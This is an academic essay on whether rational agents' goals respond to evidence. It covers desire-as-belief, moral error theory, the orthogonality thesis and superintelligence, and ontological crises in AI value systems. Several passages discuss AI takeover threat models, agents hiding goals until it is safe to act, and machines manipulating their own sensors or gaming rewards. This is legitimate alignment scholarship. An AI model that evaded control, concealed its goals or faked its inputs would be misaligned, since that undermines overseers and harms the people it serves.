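Your friend's remark was evidence about both the council and value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that without such mixed evidence the contradiction need not arise. They treat each possible world as a pair, with all the facts in one part and everything about what is good in the other. The agent's credence in a pair is the product of its credences in the two parts. If "A is good" is purely evaluative whenever A is purely factual, and the agent learns only facts, then A and "A is good" remain independent, so the equation and Invariance can both hold.

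This construction makes a desire a belief only by making it one that observation cannot change. Because the two parts are independent, no fact the agent learns can change its credence in a purely evaluative claim. Bradley and List consider the equation most defensible when A is a complete description of the facts. An agent's desires for such descriptions would then stay the same whatever facts it learned, as a utility function does.

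They don't claim that facts and values can always be kept apart like this. If the council takes good advice, its decision to build is evidence that the bridge is a good idea, so learning of the decision may reasonably make us think better of the bridge. Where there is such a connection, they argue, we should give up Invariance. So they think Lewis's proof works only in cases where Invariance, one of its premises, is implausible. Schwarz's point about scales makes this harder to accept, at least if we hold fixed the values of completely specified worlds, including what is good in them. But Invariance is still much less secure than Lewis suggested.

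### Wanting what one expects to be good

Broome (1991) proposes in *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational agent wants something to the degree that it expects that thing to be good. To find how much the agent wants A, we multiply each possible degree of goodness by the agent's credence that the world will be that good given A, and add up the results. Suppose a machine that runs a charity wants to do whatever is good for a village. It has a credence of 0.8 that a bridge would do 10 units of good and a clinic none, and of 0.2 that the reverse is true. It therefore wants the bridge to degree 8 and the clinic to degree 2. After talking to the villagers, it revises these credences to 0.3 and 0.7. It now wants the bridge to degree 3 and the clinic to degree 7, so it builds the clinic.

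This is Jeffrey's formula with "goodness" in place of "value", so it is consistent with decision theory if Jeffrey's formula is. It may still conflict with other principles. Nissan-Rozen's *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* (2015) proves that Broome's thesis can hold together with three reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

Lewis's theorem therefore rules out only the simple view that how much an agent wants something is the same as how confident it is that the thing is good. An agent's goals can still respond to evidence about value, as the charity machine's did when it chose the clinic. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept his thesis, because their disagreement is about what makes one world better than another. A Humean will say that the machine cared about the village's good from the start and learned only what that good required,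 while an anti-Humean will say that its beliefs about what is good could have given it that concern. A paperclip-maker could share all the machine's beliefs about the village and build neither the bridge nor the clinic, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it would be making a mistake.

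## The argument from reasons for belief to reasons for goals

A paperclip-maker that ignores the village is making a mistake only if it has a reason to help regardless of what it wants. Many philosophers find such categorical reasons too strange to believe in. But if Kelly is right about the Russell example, evidence gives us categorical reasons for belief. Some moral realists, who think that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, argue that if these reasons are as strange as moral reasons and we accept them anyway, strangeness is a poor objection to moral reasons.

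### Companions in guilt

The defence is a reply to the moral error theory, which J. L. Mackie put forward in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). On this theory, calling torture wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to torture, including people who would enjoy it. Since there are no such reasons, our moral judgements are all mistaken. Terence Cuneo answered in *The Normative Web* (2007) with a "companions in guilt" argument, which finds the same supposed fault in something we can't give up. Cosker-Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* (2013), sets out a version in five steps:

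1. According to the moral error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no epistemic reasons for belief.
3. There are epistemic reasons for belief.
4. So there are categorical reasons.
5. So the moral error theory is false.

The second step relies on a similarity between reasons for belief and reasons for action. A drowning child gives every passer-by a reason to help, and dinosaur bones give everyone a reason to believe that dinosaurs once existed, whether or not they want to believe it. Error theorists accept that the child is drowning and that someone could help. They doubt only that the drowning counts in favour of helping whatever the passer-by wants. They could reply that helping is an action and believing isn't, but Cosker-Rowland thinks it would be arbitrary to accept that facts can count in favour of beliefs regardless of what people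 want and to reject this for actions.

Cosker-Rowland uses a case from Cuneo against Kornblith's instrumentalism, which might seem to make reasons for belief less strange. The case resembles Max and the spoiled ending. Ella wants only peace of mind, and she is so fragile that she can keep it only by never thinking about her family. Excellent evidence that her father has cancer still seems to give her some reason to believe it.

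Some error theorists reject the third step and accept that there are no epistemic reasons. Cosker-Rowland replies that knowing something requires some justification for believing it, and justification requires a reason. On this view, if there were no epistemic reasons, nobody would know anything, including that they don't know everything.

Even if all five steps succeed, an error theorist could still defend a narrower claim. Cosker-Rowland later developed one about "second-personal" reasons in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*. These reasons come from one person's authority to make demands of another, as when you tell someone to get off your foot. If morality needs such reasons and none exist, moral judgements could be mistaken even though evidence still gives us reasons for belief.

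### Sally and the wet streets

Another way to resist the argument is to show that reasons for belief aren't strange. Heathwood first proposed this in *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments* (2009) and defended it at more length in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity* (2018). Suppose all pleasure is good in itself. A philosopher who denies that a bully's pleasure in cruelty is good would then be wrong, but wouldn't have misunderstood the word "good". So "good" can't mean "pleasant", and the same test seems to defeat any other purely factual definition of "good". Philosophers call this the open question argument.

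Suppose that Sally looks out of the window and sees wet streets. She agrees that, given everything she knows, it very probably rained, but she denies that it would be reasonable to believe it did. Sally seems to have misunderstood something, much like a person who thinks that only men with nephews are uncles. Heathwood concludes that "reasonable to believe" just means something like "likely, given one's evidence". Reasons for belief would then be ordinary facts about probability, while moral reasons would be as strange as ever. Heathwood doesn't welcome this result, because he is a moral realist. *Epistemological closed questions* similarly concludes that claims linking natural facts to epistemic ones leave no open question of the kind that moral claims leave.

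Cosker-Rowland objects that being in one's office raises the probability of dying there today but gives a healthy person no reason to expect to die there. Heathwood answers that it is a very weak reason. If two people irrationally believe that a colleague will die in the office today, the one who knows that the colleague has stayed at home is more irrational. If the definition did fail, we could repair it by saying that such a fact is a reason to *raise one's credence* slightly.

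In *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity*, Cuneo and Kyriacou defend the likeness between moral and epistemic reasons. They imagine someone who walks into a room and seems to see a table, but misses a small sign saying that the table is a painted illusion. The person's belief that there is a table looks reasonable, though the sign makes it unlikely to be true. Heathwood replies that an unread sign is not part of the person's evidence.

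The definition has a more serious problem with priors. After ten heads, the counter-inductivist thinks that tails is very likely given the evidence, and relative to their prior it is. Heathwood's definition makes it reasonable for them to expect tails if it allows any coherent prior, and it is circular if it allows only reasonable ones. Heathwood argues that wet streets make it reasonable to believe it has rained because they make rain probable, and not the other way round. That seems right once we have a prior, but it doesn't tell us which prior to have.

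### Cowie's dilemma

Christopher Cowie, in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015), argues that the companions argument must fail whether or not Heathwood is right. Suppose the departure board shows that your train leaves at 8.25. An error theorist can agree that the board is evidence, since it makes an 8.25 departure more probable. Cowie asks whether making the departure more probable is the same as giving you a categorical reason to believe that the train leaves then.

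If evidence for a claim is not itself a reason to believe it, error theorists can accept that the evidence exists but deny that it gives anyone a reason to believe the claim. They already deny that torture is wrong, so they are unlikely to mind denying this. They can even say that we know when the train leaves, if knowledge requires only evidence. The companions argument then cannot establish its third step against them.

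If the relation *is* a categorical reason, reasons for belief reduce to probabilities, which science needs anyway. Critics of categorical moral reasons usually object that they don't reduce to anything science needs. That objection wouldn't apply to reasons for belief, so the second step would fail.

Cowie favours the first answer. Kelly thinks we can have a reason to believe a fact that doesn't matter to us, but Cowie thinks we have only evidence that it is true. Reasons for belief may be like the rules of etiquette, which have real force only for someone with a reason to follow them. Cowie argues that it isn't arbitrary to treat belief and action differently, because we can form a belief without wanting anything, whereas on Hume's view we can't act without a desire. Belief also seems to aim at truth, while a desire is satisfied whenever we get what we want, good or bad.

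Michael Campbell (2017) defends the companions argument in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*. (He is not the Campbell who disputes Lewis's proof.) G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", even though it might be raining without my believing it. Campbell thinks that "I have evidence that it is raining, but no reason to believe it" is worse, because it may not describe a possible situation.

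Campbell also denies that the norms of belief are like the rules of a game. If Abe and Mie disagree about when a ball is out of play, they can each start a new game with their own rule. But if they disagree about whether some newly discovered cats are tigers, they are still talking about the same animals, so they still have a disagreement to settle. In Campbell's view, what someone counts as evidence that an animal is a tiger helps to fix what they mean by "tiger". A state of mind for which nothing counted as evidence therefore wouldn't represent anything. He also rejects Cowie's other option, that reasons for belief are only probabilities, arguing that nothing would then really require us to follow them.

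Campbell's sentence about the rain is a good argument that anyone with beliefs must treat evidence as a reason. But there seems to be no equally absurd sentence about goals. "This would hurt him, but I have no reason not to do it" is a horrible thing to say, yet we understand it and can imagine someone living by it. A defence of reasons for belief that depends on the nature of belief is therefore hard to extend to moral reasons. Campbell would say that we ask too much of moral reasons if we expect a contradiction whenever someone denies them. That may be so, but a capable agent might fail to recognise reasons that can be denied without contradiction.

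### Three further premises

Suppose that the companions argument succeeds. We still can't conclude that a capable paperclip-maker would give up paperclips unless we add at least three premises:

- *Existence:* some categorical reasons concern final goals, and they count against wanting paperclips for their own sake.
- *Discovery:* a sufficiently capable reasoner would find out about these reasons.
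- *Motivation:* finding out would move it to change its goal.

The companions argument gives no direct support to any of them. It removes one objection to the existence of moral reasons without showing that they exist. Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, tries to go further by arguing that we epistemically ought to perform some actions, and that this gives us reasons for action that don't depend on our desires. Clifford's shipowner might be an example, if he ought to have the ship inspected whether or not he wants to. But a reason to inspect a ship is not a reason to care about its passengers. A paperclip-maker could carry out every inspection that good inquiry requires and use the results to make more paperclips.

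Discovery is also harder for goals than for ways of forming beliefs, because we can't check a final goal against the truth. A reasoner could try to make its values more coherent, but if it started with strange values, it might end up with a very coherent version of them. As for motivation, Sam the psychopath was sure he had a reason to stop torturing animals and still had no desire to stop.

Someone could find all three premises fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If the probability of existence is 0.8, that of discovery given existence is 0.8, and that of motivation given both is 0.8, the probability that all three hold is only about 0.51.

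### Would a superintelligence know better?

Philosophers who write about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, have argued about the same three premises. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) considers a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control, and its second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

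An AI that escaped our control would need *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes thinking about what goals to have. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one is given. If we mean general intelligence throughout, Müller and Cannon doubt that the thesis is true, because people who reflect on their goals sometimes change them. A defender would have to claim that a superintelligence couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. If we mean instrumental intelligence throughout, the AI looks more like a program that plays Go superbly but has no information about anything beyond the board.

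Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on any new ones, but would rarely revise them. A paperclip-maker would refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems for the same reason that it would refuse to switch to collecting stamps. It might change its goal under threat. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI promises the paperclip-maker a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it switches to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, so it would agree for the sake of the paperclips.

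Müller and Cannon find it odd that a superintelligent Go player would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not realise that killing everyone would be bad. Häggström answers that it could consider the claim that killing everyone is bad and reject it as false, just as a better reasoner is less likely to conclude that the moon is green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", the claim is false when killing everyone makes no difference to the game. He admits that this reply may fail if "bad" refers to an objective moral fact, and leaves that question open.

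When a biologist asked why the paperclip-maker couldn't notice that another goal was worthier, Häggström answered that an agent that switched for this reason must have had a different goal all along. It would have wanted paperclips only until it found something better. This reply makes the stability of final goals close to true by definition, but leaves open which kind of agent we would get if we trained a powerful system to make paperclips.

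In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung separates being good at moral reasoning from caring about its results. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning about the world and learning about ethics depend on each other, citing evidence about the mental deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a superintelligence might be better than any of us at working out what one morally ought to do. But the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and a superintelligence that reasoned excellently about ethics but wanted only paperclips would have no motive to act on its moral conclusions.

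Dung also considers moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If there are knowable moral truths and internalism is true, it seems that a superintelligence would have to be moral, as Häggström suggested in 2018. Both views have many supporters. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent favoured internalism.

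But internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could say all the right things and be unmoved, but they deny that the professor would be sincerely making moral judgements. Similarly, if an AI says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't really judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung observes, is not comforting.

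This reply works well against the motivation premise, because it shows that we can't make a machine safer by redescribing what it thinks. Dung's positive evidence for orthogonality is less decisive. It is that reinforcement learning can train systems to pursue almost any reward, as when a game-playing program circles to collect points and never finishes the game. But a system that earns a reward in training need not take that reward as its goal. Dung also leaves open whether every reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

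In online debates about AI risk, some moral realists make the more modest claim that orthogonality is not obviously true. They argue that we can imagine a brilliant mind that denies evolution but reasons well about everything else, yet we would expect a general reasoner to accept evolution. Likewise, being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip-maker doesn't show that we are likely to meet one. That warning is fair, but the comparison with evolution is weaker. Someone who denies evolution will be surprised by fossils and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and it is hard to find anything that would surprise a paperclip-maker in the same way.

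### Tuesdays and Caligula

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs that would explain this choice. He knows how much the pain will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar.

Parfit's man resembles someone who believes that ravens are black until next Tuesday and white from then on, since both treat an arbitrary date as if it mattered. But when Tuesday comes, the ravens are still black, so the believer was wrong. Parfit's man correctly predicted how much the operation would hurt, so if he has made a mistake, it is not about what will happen.

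He does have a practical problem, because *during* a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone. On Monday he might pay a surgeon £1 to replace a mild operation on Wednesday with an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would gladly pay £100 to change it back, leaving him £101 poorer with the operation he started with. But this problem comes from the way his preferences change, and he could avoid it by signing a contract on Monday that he can't cancel. We would probably still think something was wrong with his preference. Realists can fairly say that if Kelly's intuition about Russell's hand is evidence of categorical reasons for belief, this intuition is evidence of categorical reasons for goals.

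Sharon Street resists that conclusion in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that such a man could be fully coherent, and would then have no reason to care about his future Tuesdays. We find this hard to accept partly because we picture an ordinary person with one odd gap in their concerns, when a fully coherent version would be much more alien. Street takes the same view of an ideally coherent version of the emperor Caligula. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that, for Street, something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny by the agent's other judgements about reasons. A Caligula who values torture above everything, and whose other values all fit with this, would therefore have conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

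Street's theory also applies to belief, so it should allow for coherent eccentrics about belief. Guardo describes Shannon, who usually accepts what follows from her other beliefs but doesn't think she should draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. She also sees no reason to prefer scientific theories that are simple or explain a lot. She is peculiar but plainly has beliefs. The counter-inductivist is a more extreme case, with coherent credences but expectations that are nearly always wrong.

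### Failing by one's own aims

Caligula and a famine-relief charity both want to reach a remote village, one to torture its people and the other to feed them. The north road has been open on nine of the last ten days and the south road on only one. Each must choose a road before seeing whether it is open. Each could use the ordinary rule based on a uniform prior or the counter-inductive rule.

| | Credence that north is open | Credence that south is open | Road chosen | Chance of arriving if the pattern continues |
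|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, ordinary rule | 0.83 | 0.17 | North | 90% |
| Charity, counter-inductive rule | 0.17 | 0.83 | South | 10% |
| Caligula, ordinary rule | 0.83 | 0.17 | North | 90% |
| Caligula, counter-inductive rule | 0.17 | 0.83 | South | 10% |

How often each agent succeeds depends heavily on its rule for forming beliefs and not at all on its goal. The counter-inductivist wants to arrive and usually doesn't, so we can criticise it without appealing to any value it doesn't share. It won't see its failures as a reason to change its rule, though, because ten more closed days on the south road would *raise* its credence that the road is open tomorrow from 0.83 to 0.91.

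We can't criticise Caligula in that way. He expects his victims to scream, they do, and he gets what he wanted. Other people may unite against him, which gives him a reason to hide his goal or to act when it is safer, but not to stop wanting it. If there are categorical reasons against torture, he is missing something important. But missing it doesn't make him worse at torturing people, so he could keep getting better at it indefinitely.

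Evolution, competition and training all tend to favour agents that succeed at what they do, so they favour roughly inductive habits, which help with almost any goal in a world as regular as ours. In a world where long runs tended to reverse, they would favour something closer to the counter-inductive rule. Small departures from good reasoning are also likely to survive where mistakes do little harm. Shannon, for example, could be an excellent engineer if the conclusions she avoided had nothing to do with engineering.

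All of this would happen even if there were no categorical reasons for belief. So the fact that capable agents follow evidence does not indicate that they have a general ability to detect categorical reasons, which they might then apply to their goals. Berker's reply to Street linked reasons for belief to likelihoods, but a similar link for goals is hard to find. Selecting machines for how many paperclips they make would favour those that cared about the village only if caring led to more paperclips.

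## What happens to a goal when the agent's picture of the world changes

Evidence gives Caligula no reason to stop wanting to torture people, because torture works as he expects. But evidence can affect a goal by showing that the things the goal refers to do not exist or are not what the agent thought they were.

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things in its world model. Most goals are about things in that ontology, such as paperclips, rooms or people. Under epistemic norms, an agent should replace a model that predicts badly with one that predicts better, even if the better model lacks those things.

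Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the model, so its utility function has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input.

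A goal about the agent's own sensory inputs would avoid the problem, since the agent keeps the same sensors whatever it learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because we usually want a machine to change the world, and it might manipulate its inputs instead. For example, a machine meant to make paperclips might feed its sensors images of paperclips without making any.

### Refining, splitting and losing a category

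In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong contrasts easy cases, such as recognising a car in a slightly different colour, with extreme changes of ontology, where it isn't clear what an agent should do. The difficulty depends on how the old categories relate to the new ones.

When chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, people who wanted water didn't have to change what they wanted. The new theory kept the category and explained what belonged to it. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they value the moving particles as they valued heat, since that is what heat always was, rather than despair that there is no real heat.

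This is sensible advice, but consistency doesn't require it. As the article acknowledges, someone who lost all interest in warmth after learning physics would be as consistent as someone who came to value particle motion.

The choice is harder when a category splits. Suppose these people had also counted the heat of chilli peppers as warmth, and one of them must choose between six hot stones and ten chillies. If every warm thing is worth 1, the chillies are worth 10 and the stones 6. Physics then shows that stones and chillies are "hot" in different senses. If only high temperature now counts, the stones are still worth 6 but the chillies are worth nothing. If both kinds of heat still count, the chillies remain the better choice. More facts about stones and chillies won't settle which value should replace the old one.

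Something similar can happen to moral values. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who oppose coercion and come to think of the mind as a group of parts that can put pressure on each other, for example through guilt. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, while the other also starts to object to coercion within the mind. They began with similar values and learned the same thing, but they now disagree.

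In the third case, the old term refers to nothing. The *Ontological crisis* page on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai doubts that this is a severe crisis, because removing gods from an ontology of gods, people and matter leaves most of it intact. That seems right about most believers, who also care about other things, such as their families. But an agent that wants only to please a god would lose the only part of its ontology that it cared about.

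In the LessWrong discussion *Which values are stable under ontology*, one commenter compares someone who has stopped believing in God to a boy who comes home expecting a cake and finds his mother hasn't baked one. The boy still wants cake, and the world is worse than he thought. Another commenter objects that a cake is good by itself, whereas believers think other things are good because God exists.

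The comparison with the boy works better for an agent whose only goal is to please the god. Suppose that pleasing him has a utility of 10, that prayer would please him if he existed, and that the agent's credence in his existence has fallen to one in a million. Prayer then has an expected utility of 0.00001. If nothing else would please him, every other act has an expected utility of 0, so the agent goes on praying. If its credence falls to exactly zero, all acts have the same expected utility and the goal no longer guides its choices. The agent has not acquired a new goal in either case.

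### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. The agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state.

The method looks for a map φ that matches each new state s with one or more old states o, where φ(o | s) is the weight on each match and the weights sum to 1. If U is the old utility function, the new one is

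U′(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U(o),

the weighted average value of the old states that match s.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both maps until either model can be used in place of the other. For example, if the agent moves left, it can predict the result by translating its present state into the old model, working out the result there and translating back. This should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc calculates how far the maps fall short using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and a computer program searches for maps that reduce the total divergence.

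He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The third column shows the results from the best map found in ten runs of the program. The last column shows the same map's results for a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

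| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over as expected. The second is less clear, because the old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and in the new corridor these descriptions fit different squares. The map favours the fourth square, but the old utility function doesn't specify which description mattered.

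The program also found several maps that no small change would improve, so the result can depend on where the search starts. A better search would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help when the new model lacks the structure that distinguished two states. Suppose a robot believes there are two rooms, one red and one blue, and wants to be in the red one. Its only action is to change rooms. It then learns that its colour sensor gives random readings in both rooms. The new model still has two rooms, but nothing in it distinguishes them, so two maps fit equally well on de Blanc's measure. One gives the first room a value of about 0.83 and the second about 0.17, and the other reverses these values.

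The method produces an answer even when nothing in the new model corresponds to what the agent valued. For example, an old model might have two states that look the same to the agent, but a god is pleased in one and displeased in the other. Prayer always leads to the first and sin to the second. If the new model has a single state with no god in it, the best map divides that state equally between the two old ones. If pleasing the god was worth 1 and displeasing him 0, the agent's situation is now worth 0.5 whatever it does.

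De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggested that, before switching the agent on, a designer could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. Changing models would then be ordinary learning with a fixed utility function. But the designer would have to foresee those models, which is hardest for the most surprising discoveries.

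### How people cope

People have kept functioning through several revolutions in physics. Dai argues that this is because we mostly don't translate our values into the terms of the new theory. Our everyday model treats ourselves, other people and lifeless matter as basic, and a person's pain works like a label attached to that person. Physics has no such label, but we keep the everyday model and the values we express in it, and use physics only when we need better predictions. We therefore never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

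Dai doubts that this will work if minds can be copied or merged. A selfish person can favor whatever they label "me" in their model of the world, but the label is ambiguous once there are two copies of them.

One commenter on Dai's post replies that our values already apply to the physical world. The world produces our everyday model through our senses and brains, and the model produces our value judgements, so we can combine the two steps into a single function from physical states to values. This would keep the coin-collecting robot from crashing, but it would preserve the robot's errors. If the robot mistakes foil-wrapped chocolate coins for money, the combined function will count a house full of them as a house full of money. To correct this, we would have to decide which of the robot's old judgements were mistakes.

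Dai also takes seriously the possibility that no translation of human values is principled enough to satisfy us, in which case some form of nihilism would be justified. Another commenter thinks the problem is that too many translations are acceptable. These worries are compatible, because if many translations fit our old judgements equally well, someone who dislikes arbitrary values may be unable to accept any of them.

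### Taylor's argument from ontological change

Taylor uses changes of ontology to argue that values depend on intelligence. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies, and the most natural way to express a utility function is in terms of some ontology, so intelligence and utility functions will be correlated. In Taylor's view, paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly the human level of intelligence but a less natural category above it.

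Taylor doubts that translation can break this link. Ideally, a new model would agree with the old one and add detail, but physics has not developed that way, so any translation distorts the old categories somewhat. We could choose the translation with the least distortion, but we would need a way to measure it, and Taylor thinks choosing a measure is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality. De Blanc's measure, for example, weights mismatches in both directions equally, but another designer might weight them differently.

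Defenders of orthogonality can reply that an intelligent agent could hold any coherent utility function stated in an accurate ontology. A particle-level definition of a paperclip would be long and have arbitrary boundaries, but an agent could still use it. A paperclip-maker would also have practical reasons to keep the ordinary concept, because it could not run a factory by tracking every electron.

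This reply defends the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, but Taylor argues against the strong form, which rules out any extra difficulty in keeping a goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) points out that a kind of mind can be possible without being stable. An agent with a goal about immortal souls would have extra difficulty keeping that goal if it learned that there were none.

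The argument still gives little reason to expect large changes in most goals. It suggests that highly intelligent agents will seldom have goals that depend on discredited theories, but it gives no reason to expect them to value stamps over paperclips, or people over either. How much goals change will depend on how often the translation is in serious doubt. For a goal about ordinary objects, that may happen only in borderline cases, such as whether a paperclip with one bend missing still counts.

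### Learning about one's own values

A change in how an agent understands its options can also be an improvement by its own standards. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's decision theory to agents that are unsure of their values. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing is much better for both.

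London and Mohseni model reflection as splitting an option into more specific versions. Suppose sharing is worth 5 to the arborist and fighting is worth 0. The arborist could share by taking the fruit or by taking the rind, but hasn't worked out how much either is worth. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, independently of the other. If the arborist agrees to share without working out the values, and is equally likely to end up with either part, the result is worth 5 on average. An arborist who works them out first can ask for the better part, which is worth 6.67 on average.

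Their theorem generalises this. If u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are the values of the two versions after reflection, and p is the probability of getting the first version without choosing, then

max(u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>) ≥ p · u<sub>1</sub> + (1 − p) · u<sub>2</sub>,

and the two sides are equal only if the versions are equally good or p is 0 or 1. Splitting one of its best present options therefore raises the value an agent can expect from its choice. The theorem assumes that reflection is free and that the decision to reflect is not itself evidence about anything. The agent must also be genuinely uncertain about the values, so that there is no chance of an exact tie. If reflection has a cost, the agent should continue only while the expected gain is at least as large, so the arborist should spend no more than 1.67 on this piece of thinking.

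The most important assumption is a reflection principle, which requires an option's present value to equal the value the agent expects to assign to it after reflection. So the arborist can expect to learn something about sharing, but can't expect to like it more or less overall.

London and Mohseni describe this process as making commitments that the agent "already endorses" more precise, and they distinguish it from experiences that transform a person's values. The two can't be told apart from the mathematics alone. Suppose a pill would randomly determine how much the arborist likes fruit and rind, with the same probabilities as before. The same calculation would favour taking the pill. Whether that is good advice depends on whether the arborist regards their later preferences as a better guide to what they want now. If they don't, the pill is changing their values rather than helping them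 discover what they value.

A paperclip-maker would not treat a later love of stamps as a discovery about what it had already wanted, so the theorem gives it no reason to risk acquiring that love. If its goal is already exact, it has nothing to learn by reflecting on that goal. The theorem is more useful to an agent with vague values. It covers cases in which old options divide into new ones, but not cases in which the thing an agent valued has disappeared from its model.

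### Concepts that good models share

Translation would be easier if all good models had certain concepts in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when we can count on this. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. They call a latent "natural" with respect to two observations if it meets two conditions:

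- *Mediation:* once we know the latent, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* either observation alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a container comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it in any reasonably large region. Once we know it, the detailed motion of the particles in one region gives us almost no information about the particles in a distant region.

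Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent that fully explains the connection between the observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, each observation carries the same information about it, and Bob's latent must contain that information to explain the connection. If her latent isn't redundant in this way, the guarantee fails because Bob could use one of the observations as his latent, and Alice might not be able to recover hers from it.

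The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The same side will nearly always come up more often in both batches, so anyone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always name that side. The theorem limits their remaining uncertainty to about 0.12 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

This helps de Blanc's temperature-controlling agent. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about different regions of the gas and explains why they are connected, temperature must be recoverable from that model, even if the model has no variable with that name. The same idea may also help with the problem, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, of giving a machine the goal of making diamonds when we don't know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of. If we can recognise carbon from many separate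 measurements, a model with different basic particles may still have to represent it.

The guarantee holds only if the old and new models agree about the relevant observations, but an agent usually replaces a model because it predicted badly. This may not matter much for everyday goals, since a new theory of physics normally agrees with the old one about how bathwater behaves. But some concepts have no natural latent behind them, such as a god's displeasure that leaves no observable trace. Similarly, someone may want an original painting rather than a perfect copy, even though no examination of the canvas could tell them apart. Even when a translation exists, the agent has to find it. Levine describes natural latents as only a first answer to whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours can't express, and mentions Eisenstat's theory of "condensation" as another approach.

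### Having a goal and keeping it

Changes of ontology threaten the part of the independence claim that says a capable agent can keep its goal as it learns. Good epistemic norms can require an agent to give up the model in which it understood its goal, without determining how the goal should be translated into the new model. Two machines could therefore start with the same goal, follow the same norms, see the same evidence and end up with different goals. Changes of ontology hardly affect the claim that a capable agent could have almost any goal in the first place, because a designer could start with an accurate model and state the goal in its terms.

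A designer could reduce this risk by building a translation rule into the goal. We use the word "water" in a similar way, for whatever the stuff in rivers turns out to be. A machine could have a box of sample paperclips and the goal of getting more things of that kind, whatever they turn out to be made of. Its goal would survive most discoveries about matter, though the machine would still need some standard for what counts as the same kind. Such a rule wouldn't help an agent devoted to a god who doesn't exist, because the agent has no samples to point to.

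## Which goals a good reasoner can keep

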